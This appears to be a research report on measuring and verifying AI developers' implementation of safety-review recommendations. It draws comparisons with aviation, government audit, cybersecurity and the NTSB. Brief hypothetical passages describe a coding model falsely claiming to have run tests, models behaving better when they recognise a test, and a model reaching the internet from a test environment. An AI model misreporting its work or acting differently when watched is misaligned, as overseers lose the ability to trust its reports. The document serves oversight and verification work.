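For gpt-oss, OpenAI acted on 9 of 12 high-urgency recommendations and 2 of the other 10. If each high-urgency recommendation is weighted *w* and each of the others 1, the weighted share acted on is (9w + 2) ÷ (12w + 10). For METR's own recommendations, METR's count gives a share of (5w + 3) ÷ (6w + 11).

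| Weight of a high-urgency item | OpenAI's count | METR's count of its own items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11/22 = 50% | 8/17 = 47% |
| 3 | 29/46 = 63% | 18/29 = 62% |
| 10 | 92/130 = 71% | 53/71 = 75% |
| Extremely large | Close to 75% | Close to 83% |

None of the weights in the table show which 3 of the 12 items OpenAI refused. All 220 possible combinations produce the same figures in OpenAI's column, so the refused items could have been requests for clearer graphs or the three most important safety tests on the list.

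The choice of weight can also decide which of two developers scores higher. Suppose each receives 2 critical recommendations and 18 minor ones. Developer A implements 1 critical item and all 18 minor ones, while developer B implements both critical items and 12 minor ones. With a weight of 3 for critical items and 1 for minor ones, A scores 88% and B scores 75%. With a weight of 10 for critical items, A scores 74% and B scores 84%. They tie at a weight of 6. A severity scale with labels such as "minor" and "critical" gives no basis for choosing between 3 and 10.

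Any finite weight also lets enough minor fixes make up for a refusal to carry out a critical recommendation. With a weight of 10, ten minor fixes count as much as one critical fix. An organisation can prevent this with a separate rule for critical items, such as one that bars a developer from releasing a model while any critical recommendation remains open. Aviation, public audit and cybersecurity all have ways of keeping the most serious items out of the average.

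### Significant safety concerns in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization, or ICAO, is the United Nations agency that sets standards for international flight. It audits how well governments supervise their aviation industries, and it does not audit the airlines themselves. The auditors work through a standard list of questions and mark each answer satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The state then receives a percentage score for "effective implementation":

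**effective implementation = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100**

This is an unweighted share. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, the auditors had 790 questions for their work from 2022 to 2024. If all 790 apply to a state, failing one lowers its score by about 0.13 percentage points, however dangerous the failure is.

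ICAO therefore separately flags a "significant safety concern" when a state lets the holder of an approval, such as an airline, keep operating without meeting minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. The flag concerns the state's supervision and doesn't necessarily mean that a particular airline or aircraft is unsafe.

According to ICAO's *Discussions on SSC and CAP*, a validation committee at ICAO has 15 days to confirm or dismiss a preliminary concern. If the committee confirms the concern, ICAO judges whether the state's response resolves it and monitors the state until the concern is resolved. ICAO also gives the technical details to all its member states, which can take their own precautions.

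ICAO (2025) reports that 11 significant safety concerns were identified and 5 were resolved from 2022 to 2024. Nine remained unresolved at the end of 2024, affecting Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. Eight of the nine dated from those three years, so only 3 of the 11 new concerns had been resolved, and the other 2 resolved concerns were older.

ICAO has a parallel programme for aviation security, which covers threats such as hijacking. Under that programme, states dealt with 17 preliminary concerns before ICAO posted them on its secure website for member states. This suggests that the prospect of being flagged can prompt states to act quickly, and that counting only confirmed flags misses some of the benefit. But 24 security concerns, in 11 states, were still unresolved at the end of 2024.

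ICAO also calculates a separate score for "priority" questions, those with a significant effect on operational safety. A low score on these questions can be an early sign of a significant safety concern, before ICAO identifies one. The priority score is still an average, so ICAO keeps the flags as well.

### A high score and a red flag

Russia's case shows why ICAO needs both measures. In March 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia allowed its airlines to register leased foreign aircraft in Russia without proof that they had left their previous registers. Many of the aircraft were registered in Bermuda, which suspended their airworthiness certificates. Russian airlines kept flying some of them abroad.

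ICAO's *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2022) reports that ICAO asked Russia on 28 March how it ensured that aircraft had left their old registers, but did not receive evidence of this. On 26 May, the validation committee concluded that it should confirm a significant safety concern unless Russia resolved the problem by 15 June. ICAO notified Russia and the other member states of the concern on 15 June.

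Russia's overall score was 80.69%, compared with a global average of about 68%. Russia cited this score when it contested the flag in its paper *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025). It also cited its 77.4% airworthiness score, above ICAO's 75% target, and an accident rate below the world average. It called the flag politically motivated and asked ICAO's Assembly to change how the organisation assigns and publishes such flags.

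The overall score is weak evidence against the flag because it came from an audit in 2014–2015, years before Russia changed its registration rules. Russia's complaint about the flag's breadth is stronger, because the public flag covers all of airworthiness although thousands of Russian aircraft had only one registration. ICAO also confirmed the concern without a separate on-site audit.

The decision also had some connection to politics. ICAO's Council, which consists of governments, had discussed the registrations on 7 March and asked ICAO's staff to take appropriate action. But the criterion, whether an aircraft had left its old register, was narrow and factual, which made the decision easier to defend than a general judgement about Russian aviation would have been.

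### GAO's priority recommendations

GAO identifies its most important recommendations and reports on them in letters to the heads of selected agencies. *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), GAO's letter to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), defines a priority recommendation as one that may significantly improve government operations, for example by saving large sums, eliminating fraud or mismanagement, or making progress on a problem that GAO considers high-risk. The designation therefore covers financial value as well as potential harm.

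The letter puts the VA's overall implementation rate at 88% for recommendations GAO made five years earlier, above the government-wide rate. It also reports that the VA implemented only 2 of its 29 priority recommendations (7%) in the year to May 2026. GAO added three, leaving 30 open.

The VA's 88% rate for recommendations in general and its 7% rate for priority recommendations can't be compared directly. The 88% covers recommendations that the department had five years to carry out, while the 7% measures one year's progress on a list that contained only unfinished work at the start. But a reader who saw only the 88% rate would not know that 30 priority recommendations were still open.

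The VA's programme to replace its electronic health records allows a fairer comparison, because GAO reports on a complete set of recommendations. GAO made 18 and designated 12 as priorities because they were critical to the success of future deployments. By December 2025, the VA had fully implemented 2 of the 18, or 11%. Both were among the 6 non-priority recommendations, so the VA had fully implemented 33% of those and 0% of the priority ones.

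GAO sends similar letters to other agencies. Four of the 2026 letters, including GAO's to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, GAO's to the Department of Defense and GAO's to the Office of Management and Budget, show how their lists of priority recommendations changed:

| Agency | At start | Implemented | Lost priority status | Closed as no longer valid | Added | At end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
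| Veterans Affairs | 29 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 30 |
| National Intelligence | 14 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Defense | 79 | 17 | 16 | 0 | 7 | 53 |
| Management and Budget | 37 | 11 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 159 | 31 | 29 | 8 | 18 | 109 |

The period is about two years for the Office of Management and Budget and about one year for the others. Together, the agencies implemented 31 of the 159 items (19%), and GAO removed priority status from almost as many.

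The National Intelligence list shrank by 57%, but the office implemented only one item. GAO removed priority status from the other eight, and it may have had good reasons, since an agency's duties and risks change. GAO publishes the removals, so readers can distinguish them from completed work. An AI developer or reviewer that reported only the number of open critical recommendations could lower that number by downgrading some of them, without readers noticing.

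GAO can't force agencies to act, but it also sends the letters to congressional committees. Congress can hold hearings, write a recommendation into law or withhold money. AI reviewers have no equivalent unless a regulator or the developer's board agrees to attach consequences to their critical recommendations.

### Deadlines for exploited software flaws

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, adding a software flaw when it has evidence that attackers are using it. For example, CISA added a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a networking product, in July 2025, according to Cal Poly's *Feed aggregator*, which republishes CISA's alerts.

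The catalogue began in 2021 with a directive that set deadlines for federal civilian agencies to fix the listed flaws. An agency that had fixed 99% of its known flaws would still violate the directive if any of the remaining 1% were listed and past their deadline.

In June 2026, CISA issued a directive that sets deadlines based on risk. *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) lists the four criteria: whether the device is exposed, whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate an attack, and whether the flaw would give them full control. Agencies must fix a flaw within three days if it meets all four.

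In the directive, CISA also tells agencies to defer action on lower-risk flaws (CISA, 2026). An agency could therefore follow the directive well and still have a low overall repair rate, because its staff concentrated on the few flaws that mattered most. Measuring the share of flaws repaired, without weighting them by severity, would penalise the agency for setting sensible priorities.

Deadlines work only if someone enforces them. Under the 2021 directive, agencies had to report whether they had fixed the listed flaws, but they faced no penalty for missing deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to meet the new deadlines, so it is too early to judge the results.

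### The strength of the action

Severity measures how much a problem matters, but a developer can respond to a critical recommendation with an action that is unlikely to solve the problem. Suppose a model under test reaches the internet because an engineer misconfigured the test environment. The company could physically disconnect the environment from the internet or remind its engineers to check the settings. It might count either action as implementing a recommendation to prevent this from happening again.

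Health care has a way to distinguish such responses. The VA's patient safety centre developed an action hierarchy, which ranks actions by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. A tube connector that can't fit the wrong device works even when a nurse is tired or new to the ward, whereas a warning label works only if the nurse reads it. The examples for AI in this table are suggestions, since the hierarchy was written for hospitals:

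| Strength | Actions in health care | Possible equivalents for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Redesigning equipment or buildings, making an error physically impossible, simplifying a process | Removing a test environment's route to the internet |
| Medium | Checklists, more staff, fewer distractions, software improvements | Software that alerts a person when a model tries to connect |
| Weak | Training, new policies, warnings, double checks | Reminding engineers to check the settings |

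*Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas et al., 2018) applied this hierarchy to public hospitals in Victoria, Australia. A root cause analysis is an investigation into the underlying causes of an accident. The study covered all 227 such analyses of the most serious patient safety events from 2010 to 2015, which contained 1,137 recommendations. An expert rated 8% of the recommendations as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak. In 72% of the analyses, the investigators made no strong recommendations.

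These percentages describe what investigators recommended, before any hospital decided what to implement. If the hospitals had refused every strong recommendation and carried out all the others, their implementation share would have been 92%. Even if they had carried out every recommendation, most of the actions would have been weak or medium. Reviewers can therefore cause the problem by recommending training when the work needs a redesign.

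The study rated actions by type and did not measure whether patients became safer. A simple warning may be enough for a small problem, and an expensive redesign can address the wrong cause. Wood and Wiegmann (2020), in *Beyond the corrective action hierarchy*, argue that strong fixes are necessary but insufficient, because organisations tend to apply them one event at a time without changing the conditions that lead to many errors. For example, a developer may block one route to the internet but keep the rushed testing process that left it open.

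ICAO's scores show a similar difference between writing rules and applying them. ICAO divides a state's duties into eight elements. Five cover what the state must establish, such as laws, qualified staff and guidance. The other three cover how it uses them, by licensing operators, monitoring them and resolving safety problems. From 2014 to 2024, average scores rose by 9.6 percentage points across the first five elements but by only 3.7 points across the other three. The score for resolving safety problems rose by 2 points, to 57%, the lowest of the eight.

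The actions for gpt-oss were mostly changes to an experiment and to the paper describing it, so the health care hierarchy doesn't fit them well. The ten entries OpenAI lists as implemented can still be sorted by kind of work. Four mainly changed how the company presented its assumptions and results, for example by adding graphs and separating refusals from other failures. Five involved new tests, new training data or checks on the experiment itself. The entry on clear criteria combined edits to the text with a rerun of one model. Clearer reporting can matter a lot in a methodology review, but it can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability if the underlying test is poor.

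To include strength in the formula, one can replace *d* with a number between 0 and 1 for the action's expected effect. Suppose a developer implements 8 minor recommendations, each with a weight of 1, and 2 critical ones, each with a weight of 10, and these are all the recommendations it received. If the minor fixes work fully but the critical ones are addressed only with training, with an assumed effect of 0.2, the result is (8 + 4)/28, or 43%, compared with a plain share of 100%. The 0.2 is a guess, and a reader would learn more from a statement that the developer answered both critical recommendations with training.

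### Objections to severity ratings

Severity ratings depend on judgement, and AI reviewers have less evidence to guide them than other auditors have. ICAO can draw on decades of accidents, and CISA can observe attacks as they happen. Nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI, so competent reviewers may disagree about whether a missing test is critical. AI developers and reviewers also have no common scale for rating recommendations. Even a common scale would not show which remedy is right. The gpt-oss reviewers, for example, rated conflicting recommendations about ProtocolQA as highly urgent.

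To get the developer's attention, reviewers may also rate too many items as serious. The gpt-oss reviewers labelled 12 of the 22 recommendations (55%) as high urgency, whereas GAO gave priority status to 30 of the VA's 217 open recommendations (14%). They may have been right, since OpenAI had asked for advice shortly before a release. But when more than half the list is high urgency, the label does little to help the developer decide what to do first.

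The organisation under review has the opposite incentive. Russia publicly lobbied against a flag, so other states could read its arguments and check its figures. An AI developer can argue its case privately when discussing a draft, and a reviewer that depends on the developer for access may find it hard to refuse.

Criteria based on observable facts can limit both kinds of pressure. CISA asks whether attackers are already using a flaw, which leaves less room for argument than a scale from 1 to 10. Someone reviewing an AI system could ask whether a tester had demonstrated the failure, whether another safeguard would stop it, and whether the developer could reverse the harm. The developer of an open-weight model often could not. These criteria would still miss some dangers that nobody has demonstrated yet, so reviewers would need to be able to rate an item as critical on other grounds and explain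 why.

Percentages based on so few items are also imprecise. Each of the 12 high-urgency gpt-oss items changes the rate by about 8 percentage points, and each of METR's 6 changes it by about 17. If the 12 items were a random sample of how OpenAI responds to urgent advice, the 95% confidence interval around 75% would run from about 47% to 91%. They were not a random sample, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. It therefore makes more sense to read the three refusals than to compare 75% with another company's 80%.

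### The case for the plain count

The plain count has one important advantage over every weighted measure: nobody can improve it by changing the ratings afterwards. Suppose OpenAI had refused the three high-urgency items and then persuaded the reviewers to downgrade them. There is no sign that this happened, but the effect would have been large:

| Measure | With the original ratings | With the three refused items downgraded |
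|---|---|---|
| Plain share | 11/22 = 50% | 11/22 = 50% |
| High-urgency share | 9/12 = 75% | 9/9 = 100% |
| Weighted share, with a weight of 10 | 92/130 = 71% | 92/103 = 89% |

The plain count is also easy to check, because a reader needs only the list and the status labels. For a weighted share, people must also agree on the classes, the rating of each item and the weights, and a company that dislikes the result can dispute any of the three. A crude measure that stays the same may be more useful for tracking one company over time than a sophisticated one that changes every year.

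This advantage applies only once the list is final, since splitting, merging or dropping recommendations can change the plain count. The count is also unaffected by changes in severity ratings only because it ignores severity, which is a serious drawback.

A combination can keep most of the benefits of both. The reviewer fixes the list and the severity ratings when it delivers the recommendations, before the developer decides which to accept. If new evidence later justifies a different rating, the reviewer records the change, the date and the reason, and keeps the original rating visible. The published results then include:

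- the plain count;
- the count for each severity class, using the original ratings;
- every critical recommendation that remains open, listed individually;
- the kind of action the developer took on each critical recommendation it counts as implemented.

The developer could still lobby for lower ratings before delivery, so this works best if the reviewer sets the ratings without the developer's approval. A board or regulator can add a rule that blocks any release while a critical item is open, or that requires a named person to accept the remaining risk. The rule would apply to each critical item separately, so no number of minor fixes could make up for an open one.

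A weighted share is optional in this system. It could help a company manage hundreds of open items internally, as long as the company fixes the weights in advance. For a review with about 20 recommendations, it would add little to the class counts and the list of open critical items.

OpenAI published much of this for gpt-oss. If it had also published a definition of "high urgency" and the reviewers' original wording and ratings, an outsider could have checked whether the three refused recommendations were the most serious ones left and whether any of the eight undescribed ones deserved a higher rating.

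## Status labels and independent verification

Plain and weighted shares both depend on someone labelling each item correctly. Weighting increases the error caused by a wrong label on a serious item. On a list of 18 minor recommendations and 2 critical ones, wrongly marking one critical item as implemented adds 5 percentage points to the plain share. If critical items have a weight of 10 and minor items a weight of 1, it adds 26 points to the weighted share.

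The developer often chooses the status label. It knows the most about the work but benefits from a high count. The reviewer, or an auditor who had no part in the review, could choose instead. Whoever chooses needs a rule about evidence, because a manager's assurance, a revised document and a successful test differ greatly in how well they show that a recommendation was implemented.

### Closure after acceptable and unacceptable action

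The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent more of them. Its board members decide the status of each recommendation, and the recipient does not. NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines the main ways to close one:

| Closed status | When the NTSB uses it |
|---|---|
| Exceeds recommended action | The recipient did more than the NTSB had envisioned |
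| Acceptable action | The recipient completed an action that complies with the recommendation |
| Acceptable alternate action | The recipient did something else that meets the objective |
| Unacceptable action | The recipient disagrees and more discussion would not change its mind, or it missed the time limits |
| Reconsidered | The recipient convinced the NTSB that the action would not work or would cause other problems, or it already complied |
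| No longer applicable | Events removed the need for the action |
| Superseded | A newer recommendation contains the necessary parts of the old one |

The NTSB has a separate closed status for recipients that never reply. Its open statuses also distinguish acceptable responses from unacceptable ones, so a reader can see a disagreement years before the NTSB closes the recommendation.

These distinctions matter because "closed" can be mistaken for success. In July 2019, the NTSB (2019) announced that it had closed eight recommendations linked to its list of most wanted safety improvements. It closed six after action it judged acceptable or better, one after unacceptable action, and the eighth for a separate reason.

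For 2025, NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* reports 67 closures after acceptable action and 9 after unacceptable action. A list that labelled items only as "closed" would show 76 without separating the two. Dividing 67 by the 131 recommendations that the NTSB issued that year would not give an implementation share. Closure usually takes several years, so most of the 67 closures probably concern recommendations from earlier years. The NTSB also counts a new recommendation once, however many organisations receive it, but counts closures separately for each recipient.

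The NTSB's labels are less informative about evidence. By definition, it closes a recommendation as acceptable when the recipient's response indicates that the work is complete. In April 2026, for example, it closed three recommendations to the aircraft manufacturer De Havilland Canada after a seaplane crash that killed ten people. Someone had left out a lock ring, and a part that controlled the aircraft's pitch came apart in flight. De Havilland Canada rewrote its maintenance manual to require a new ring whenever mechanics repair or disassemble the part, clarified the assembly instructions, and warned operators about unapproved seals.

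The NTSB could confirm most of this by reading the manual and the warning, but someone would have to inspect aircraft to find out whether mechanics follow the new instructions.

### Labels based on published evidence

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta funds it through a trust. The board also recommends changes to Meta's policies, and Meta has to answer publicly within 60 days but doesn't have to agree.

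The Oversight Board's labels depend on what Meta has published. The board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* describes one label for implementation demonstrated by published information, and another for work that Meta reports having done, or says it had already done, without publishing anything to demonstrate it. The board also labels recommendations that Meta omitted or reframed, meaning that Meta answered a different request from the one the board made.

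The board's tracking page puts omitted, declined and reframed recommendations into one category, unless Meta declined after a feasibility assessment. The board's annual report is more useful for finding refusals because it counts declined recommendations separately from omitted and reframed ones.

### One refused request under three systems

Suppose a reviewer asks a developer to monitor every action that its AI agents take, and the developer refuses because this would take too much computing power. A list that labels recommendations only as open or closed would show this one as open until the developer stopped tracking it, and then as closed. Readers couldn't tell it apart from a recommendation that the developer had implemented.

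The NTSB would first label the recommendation "open, await response". If the developer declined it, the NTSB would switch the label to "open, unacceptable response" while it tried to change the developer's mind. If that failed, it would close the recommendation with the label "unacceptable action". The Oversight Board would label the recommendation as declined, with a note if the developer had first studied whether the work was feasible.

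The result changes if the developer refuses less directly:

| What the developer does | Plain list | NTSB | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses because of the cost | Closed | Closed, unacceptable action | Declined |
| Studies the request, refuses, and convinces the reviewer that another safeguard makes it unnecessary | Closed | Closed, reconsidered | Declined after feasibility assessment |
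| Promises to "improve monitoring" instead | Closed | Open, unacceptable response, then closed, unacceptable action | Omitted or reframed |
| Replies that it already monitors every action, but publishes no proof | Closed | Closed, reconsidered, if the NTSB believes it | Reported without published proof |

The NTSB's system is better for the second case because its label records that the reviewer now agrees with the refusal. The Oversight Board's system is better for the fourth, where the developer's claim might be false. An AI reviewer could combine the two systems by recording whether it accepts the outcome of each item and what evidence supports that outcome.

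Reviewers of AI systems would need to be careful with the label "no longer applicable", which the NTSB uses when, for example, a recipient has gone out of business. A developer that retires the model under review could argue that a recommendation no longer applies, but the next model may have the same problem if it comes from similar training data and methods. The NTSB's "superseded" label would be better in that case, since it requires a new recommendation that keeps the necessary parts of the old one.

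### The same record from 19% to 77%

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives totals for each label as of 18 August 2025:

| Label | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation demonstrated by published information | 60 | 19% |
| Partial implementation demonstrated by published information | 47 | 15% |
| Progress reported | 89 | 28% |
| Reported as implemented or as existing work, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
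| Declined after feasibility assessment | 12 | 4% |
| Declined | 34 | 11% |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 | 8% |
| Total | 315 | 100% |

The headline depends on how many of these labels count as success:

| Labels included | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated in full | 60 | 19% |
| Also demonstrated in part | 107 | 34% |
| Also reported without published proof | 154 | 49% |
| Also in progress | 243 | 77% |

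The board's headline figure is that 74% of 317 recommendations "are implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". These categories match the broadest definition, for which the table gives 77% of 315. The board doesn't explain the difference. It may have calculated the two figures on different dates, and recommendations awaiting a first reply would not appear in the table.

The board was open about what its headline figure included, but these details are easily lost when others report it. Social Media Today, reporting on the board's later five-year review, wrote that Meta "has implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations. If the labels were split in roughly the same proportions as in August 2025, published information showed full implementation for only about a quarter of that 75%.

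Meta's headline figure in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) is that it has committed to implement, or to explore whether it can implement, 80% of 326 recommendations. A recommendation can therefore count towards the 80% before Meta has decided to accept it.

The narrowest share is also unfair to Meta in one respect, because the board makes new recommendations every year and some take a long time to carry out. Comparing shares across years partly corrects for this. The board's year-on-year changes imply that its previous report covered 261 recommendations, and that published information showed Meta had implemented 75 of them in full or in part. That share rose from 29% to 34%, while the broadest one rose only from 76% to 77%, so Meta's demonstrated record improved more than the headline figure suggested. Over the same period, the number of omitted or reframed recommendations rose from 16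 to 26.

### Partial implementation

Unlike the Oversight Board, the NTSB has no label for partial implementation. It considers a recipient to have done enough only if the recipient has met the recommendation or its objective. This encourages recipients to finish, but a company that did most of the work can have the same status as one that did nothing.

A separate label works only if people keep it separate when they count. In Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, the company marks an item "Complete" when it has finished implementing it in full or in part. It marks an item "No Further Updates" if it has refused or if it says it already does the work. The table lists 33 recommendations that Meta answered between 22 August 2025 and 7 August 2026:

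- Meta marked 7 as complete, of which it had agreed to implement only 2 in full and 5 in part.
- It marked 7 as needing no further updates, of which 2 were refusals and 5 were existing work.
- It marked 19 as in progress, including 6 whose feasibility it was still assessing.

For example, the board asked Meta to invest in stronger tools for detecting AI-generated audio, video and images. Meta agreed to implement this in part and marked it complete. A reader who looked only at the final column would think the board got everything it asked for. The response column shows that Meta agreed to only part of the request, so the full table is less misleading than the status labels alone.

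Giving half credit for partial work is a common compromise. The Oversight Board's 107 demonstrated items would then yield (60 + 23.5)/315, or 27%. For METR's 17 gpt-oss recommendations, half credit for the disputed item about clear criteria would yield 8.5/17, or 50%. But half credit treats every unfinished part as equally important. If a developer monitors 60% of its agents' actions, the value of that work depends on whether the other 40% includes actions by the agents with the most access. A one-line description of what remains is more useful than the half point.

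The reviewer can prevent some disputes by writing the test for completion into the recommendation. The Oversight Board sometimes does this. For example, it asked Meta to let content moderators see every image in a multi-image post, and said it would consider this implemented when Meta shared internal documents detailing the change.

The test has to match the request, though. The board also wanted labels on manipulated media to appear in each user's chosen language, and said it would consider this implemented when Meta published which languages the labels were available in. Meta could pass that test by publishing a short list while many users still saw labels they couldn't read.

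### What audit standards require

Auditors have formal rules for checking whether an organisation has acted on their advice. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, replaced its standards in 2024, as its *How to Implement Global Internal Audit Standards Public Sector* (2025) explains. Standard 15.2 of the new set requires internal auditors to confirm that managers have implemented the auditors' recommendations or the managers' own action plans.

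Auditors need an established method for following up on recommendations. They must ask about progress, carry out follow-up assessments based on risk, and update each item's status in a tracking system. More significant findings require more checking. If managers miss a completion date, the auditors must get and record an explanation and take the matter to the chief audit executive, who decides whether the delay amounts to accepting too much risk.

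National audit offices follow the standard ISSAI 3000 for performance audits, which examine whether government programmes work well and use money sensibly. *GUID 3920* (2025), guidance from INTOSAI, the international organisation of these offices, treats follow-up as the last of four audit phases, after planning, conducting and reporting.

ISSAI 3000 requires auditors to follow up earlier findings and recommendations as appropriate. They must focus on whether the audited body has adequately addressed the problem and remedied the underlying situation after a reasonable time. The audit office reports the results to the legislature where possible.

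Auditors following the two standards can reach different conclusions about the same item. Suppose an internal auditor recommended that a developer train its staff to check test environments before use. If everyone has taken the course, the auditor can confirm under Standard 15.2 that the developer did what it promised. A public auditor following ISSAI 3000 would also want to know whether misconfigured environments had become less common.

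Neither standard sets the amount of evidence in advance, so auditors must use judgement. For the request to monitor every agent action, an auditor could ask the responsible manager whether this is being done, which takes minutes but mostly tests the manager's honesty and knowledge. The auditor could inspect the software's settings and a sample of its logs to see whether it was running. Or the auditor could stage harmless forbidden actions and count how many alerts reached a person. Only this last check covers the whole chain from action to response, and a critical item justifies the extra work.

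The Oversight Board has tried to measure outcomes in a similar way. It had advised Meta to stop removing posts simply because they applied the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", to people Meta had designated as dangerous. After Meta changed the rule, the board's data team found a 19.5% increase in daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views. The team used a research library of Meta content, so it didn't need to rely on the company's account. But it compared two periods without a control group, so news events may explain some of the increase.

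The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a weaker requirement for AI developers. As Gomez and colleagues describe it, a company that signs must make someone responsible for assessing how well it manages systemic risks, and must report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The company can choose who does the assessment and whether to adopt the IIA's follow-up rules.

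### How reliable are self-reports?

The Oversight Board's totals provide a limited test of self-reporting. Published information showed that 107 recommendations were fully or partially implemented. Meta said it had implemented another 47 or was already doing what they recommended, but it published no proof. Outsiders could therefore confirm full implementation of 39% of these 154 recommendations and partial implementation of 31%, but could not confirm Meta's claims about the other 31%.

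This doesn't show that Meta's claims were false. Some changes to internal systems leave no public trace, and publishing the details could help people evade the rules. Meta itself may also have described many of the partial items as partial. The 31% measures how much readers had to take on trust, and anywhere from none to all of the 47 claims could be false.

In a smaller test, the gpt-oss review, METR disagreed with one of the nine labels OpenAI had given to METR's recommendations. A developer has good reason to label carefully if it expects the reviewer to publish a separate count, so the error rate may be higher when nobody checks the labels.

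A better test would be to take a random sample of the items the recipient marked as implemented and examine the evidence for each. The sample has to be fairly large. If a developer has marked 20 items as implemented and 4 of them are unfinished, a random sample of 5 would miss all four 28% of the time, and a sample of 10 would miss them about 4% of the time. Since most AI reviews produce short lists, it would usually be simpler to check every item that matters.

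A label that was correct when assigned can later become wrong. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial chemical accidents, uses statuses much like the NTSB's. *Recommendation Statuses* explains that the CSB also periodically surveys major closed recommendations to see whether recipients still follow them. Most tracking systems don't track an item after it is closed.

### Fixes that work only on the reported example

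A fix to an AI model is harder to verify than a guard on a factory machine, which an inspector can look at. When a developer trains a model to stop doing something, an inspector can only observe the model's behaviour in a limited number of situations.

Suppose a reviewer reports that a coding model sometimes claims to have run tests it never ran. The reviewer includes 20 examples, and the developer trains the model until it handles all 20 correctly. The model may have become more honest about its work in general, or it may have learned to behave well only in situations that closely resemble the examples. In the second case, it might still make false claims in another programming language or during a longer task.

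Rerunning the 20 examples can't distinguish between these possibilities. The verifier needs fresh cases that the developer has not seen, chosen from the whole range of situations that the recommendation was meant to cover. If the model still fails in a fraction *p* of those situations, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases reveal no failure is:

**chance of missing the problem = (1 − p)ⁿ**

With a failure rate of 5%, a test of 20 fresh cases would miss the problem 36% of the time, and a test of 60 would miss it about 5% of the time. Detecting a failure rate of 1% with the same reliability as the 60-case test takes about 300 cases. If a model performs a million such tasks a day, a 1% failure rate would still produce 10,000 false claims daily. These figures assume that the cases are independent. Sixty small variations on one example provide much less information than sixty different tasks.

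It is hard to keep test cases fresh, because the developer will want to see any that the model fails and may then train on them. The verifier can show engineers some of the cases to help them understand the problem and reserve the rest for the next check. METR's advice that Anthropic reserve some of its alignment tests served the same purpose.

The verifier should also choose the test, because a developer that designs both the fix and its test may make the same wrong assumption in each. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own measures, not just validate the ones a company has selected.

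### Fixes that a later model undoes

A developer can fix a problem properly and later reintroduce it by accident. This can happen when it trains the next model on different data, replaces the monitoring software, or gives the model new tools that create situations the old tests never covered. Software engineers guard against this with regression tests, which they rerun after every change to check that old faults haven't returned.

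An AI developer could do the same by turning each closed recommendation into a set of test cases and running them on every release. In the coding example, the developer would check each new model for false claims about software tests and reopen the recommendation if the failure rate rose above an agreed limit. The developer has to set the limit in advance, because models don't always give the same answer twice and a single failure in 300 cases may not mean the model has become worse.

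Regression tests lose value with age. Engineers look at them while improving the model, and the cases may end up in training data. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. A fixed set of cases is still useful for comparing releases, but the verifier needs to add new cases for each release to check whether the fix works more generally.

Brundage and colleagues propose a schedule that combines three kinds of checking. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Automated monitoring would run continuously to detect fast changes, such as those in model behaviour or software settings.

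### Expiry dates for closed items

A regression test helps only if someone remembers to run it. With an expiry date, an item returns to the open list unless someone verifies it again, so a forgotten test is visible. Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar for audit findings. Each finding would state the assumptions it depends on and automatically lose its validity when a key assumption stopped being true.

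Some published reviews already limit their conclusions to a specific date. METR, for example, limited its judgement of the risk from automated research at Anthropic to the models the company had on 15 July 2026. A developer could include a similar limit in a status label, such as "implemented, verified on the June model, expires at the next major release".

If "implemented" labels never expire, the share of a fixed list of recommendations marked as implemented can't fall. Suppose a developer has implemented 15 of 20 recommendations, and 12 of the 15 depend on how the model behaves. If each of those 12 has a 90% chance of surviving each new release, about 8.7 will still work after three releases. Adding the other 3 gives a true share of about 59%, while the published figure is still 75%. The 90% is invented because nobody has published a survival rate for fixes to AI models, though regular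 retesting would produce one.

The right expiry date depends on what the developer changed. Gomez and colleagues rate three types of audit by how quickly their conclusions become outdated, how much they cost, and how much they interfere with releases:

| Subject of the audit | Speed at which conclusions become outdated | Cost | Interference with releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | High | High | High |
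| Surrounding systems, such as monitoring and access controls | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Low | Low | Low |

These are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that the fixes that most need frequent rechecking also take the most resources to recheck. Model audits require scarce specialists and secure access to the model, while people with ordinary experience in security or governance can do much of the other work.

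### Cost and access

Rechecking every closed item at every major release would quickly become impractical. A developer with 15 closed items and three major releases a year would need 45 checks. If 3 of the items are critical, it could have an outsider verify those at every release and check the other 12 once a year, for 21 checks in total. This follows the IIA's principle that the significance of the finding should determine the effort.

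Automation would further reduce the effort, since an existing test is easy to run again. Gomez and colleagues also point out that many frontier developers already include outside evaluations in their release process, so adding some retests would take less effort than starting from nothing. But they warn that auditing may be infeasible for internal models that change rapidly before release. For those, a developer could verify the surrounding safeguards first and retest the model once it has a stable version.

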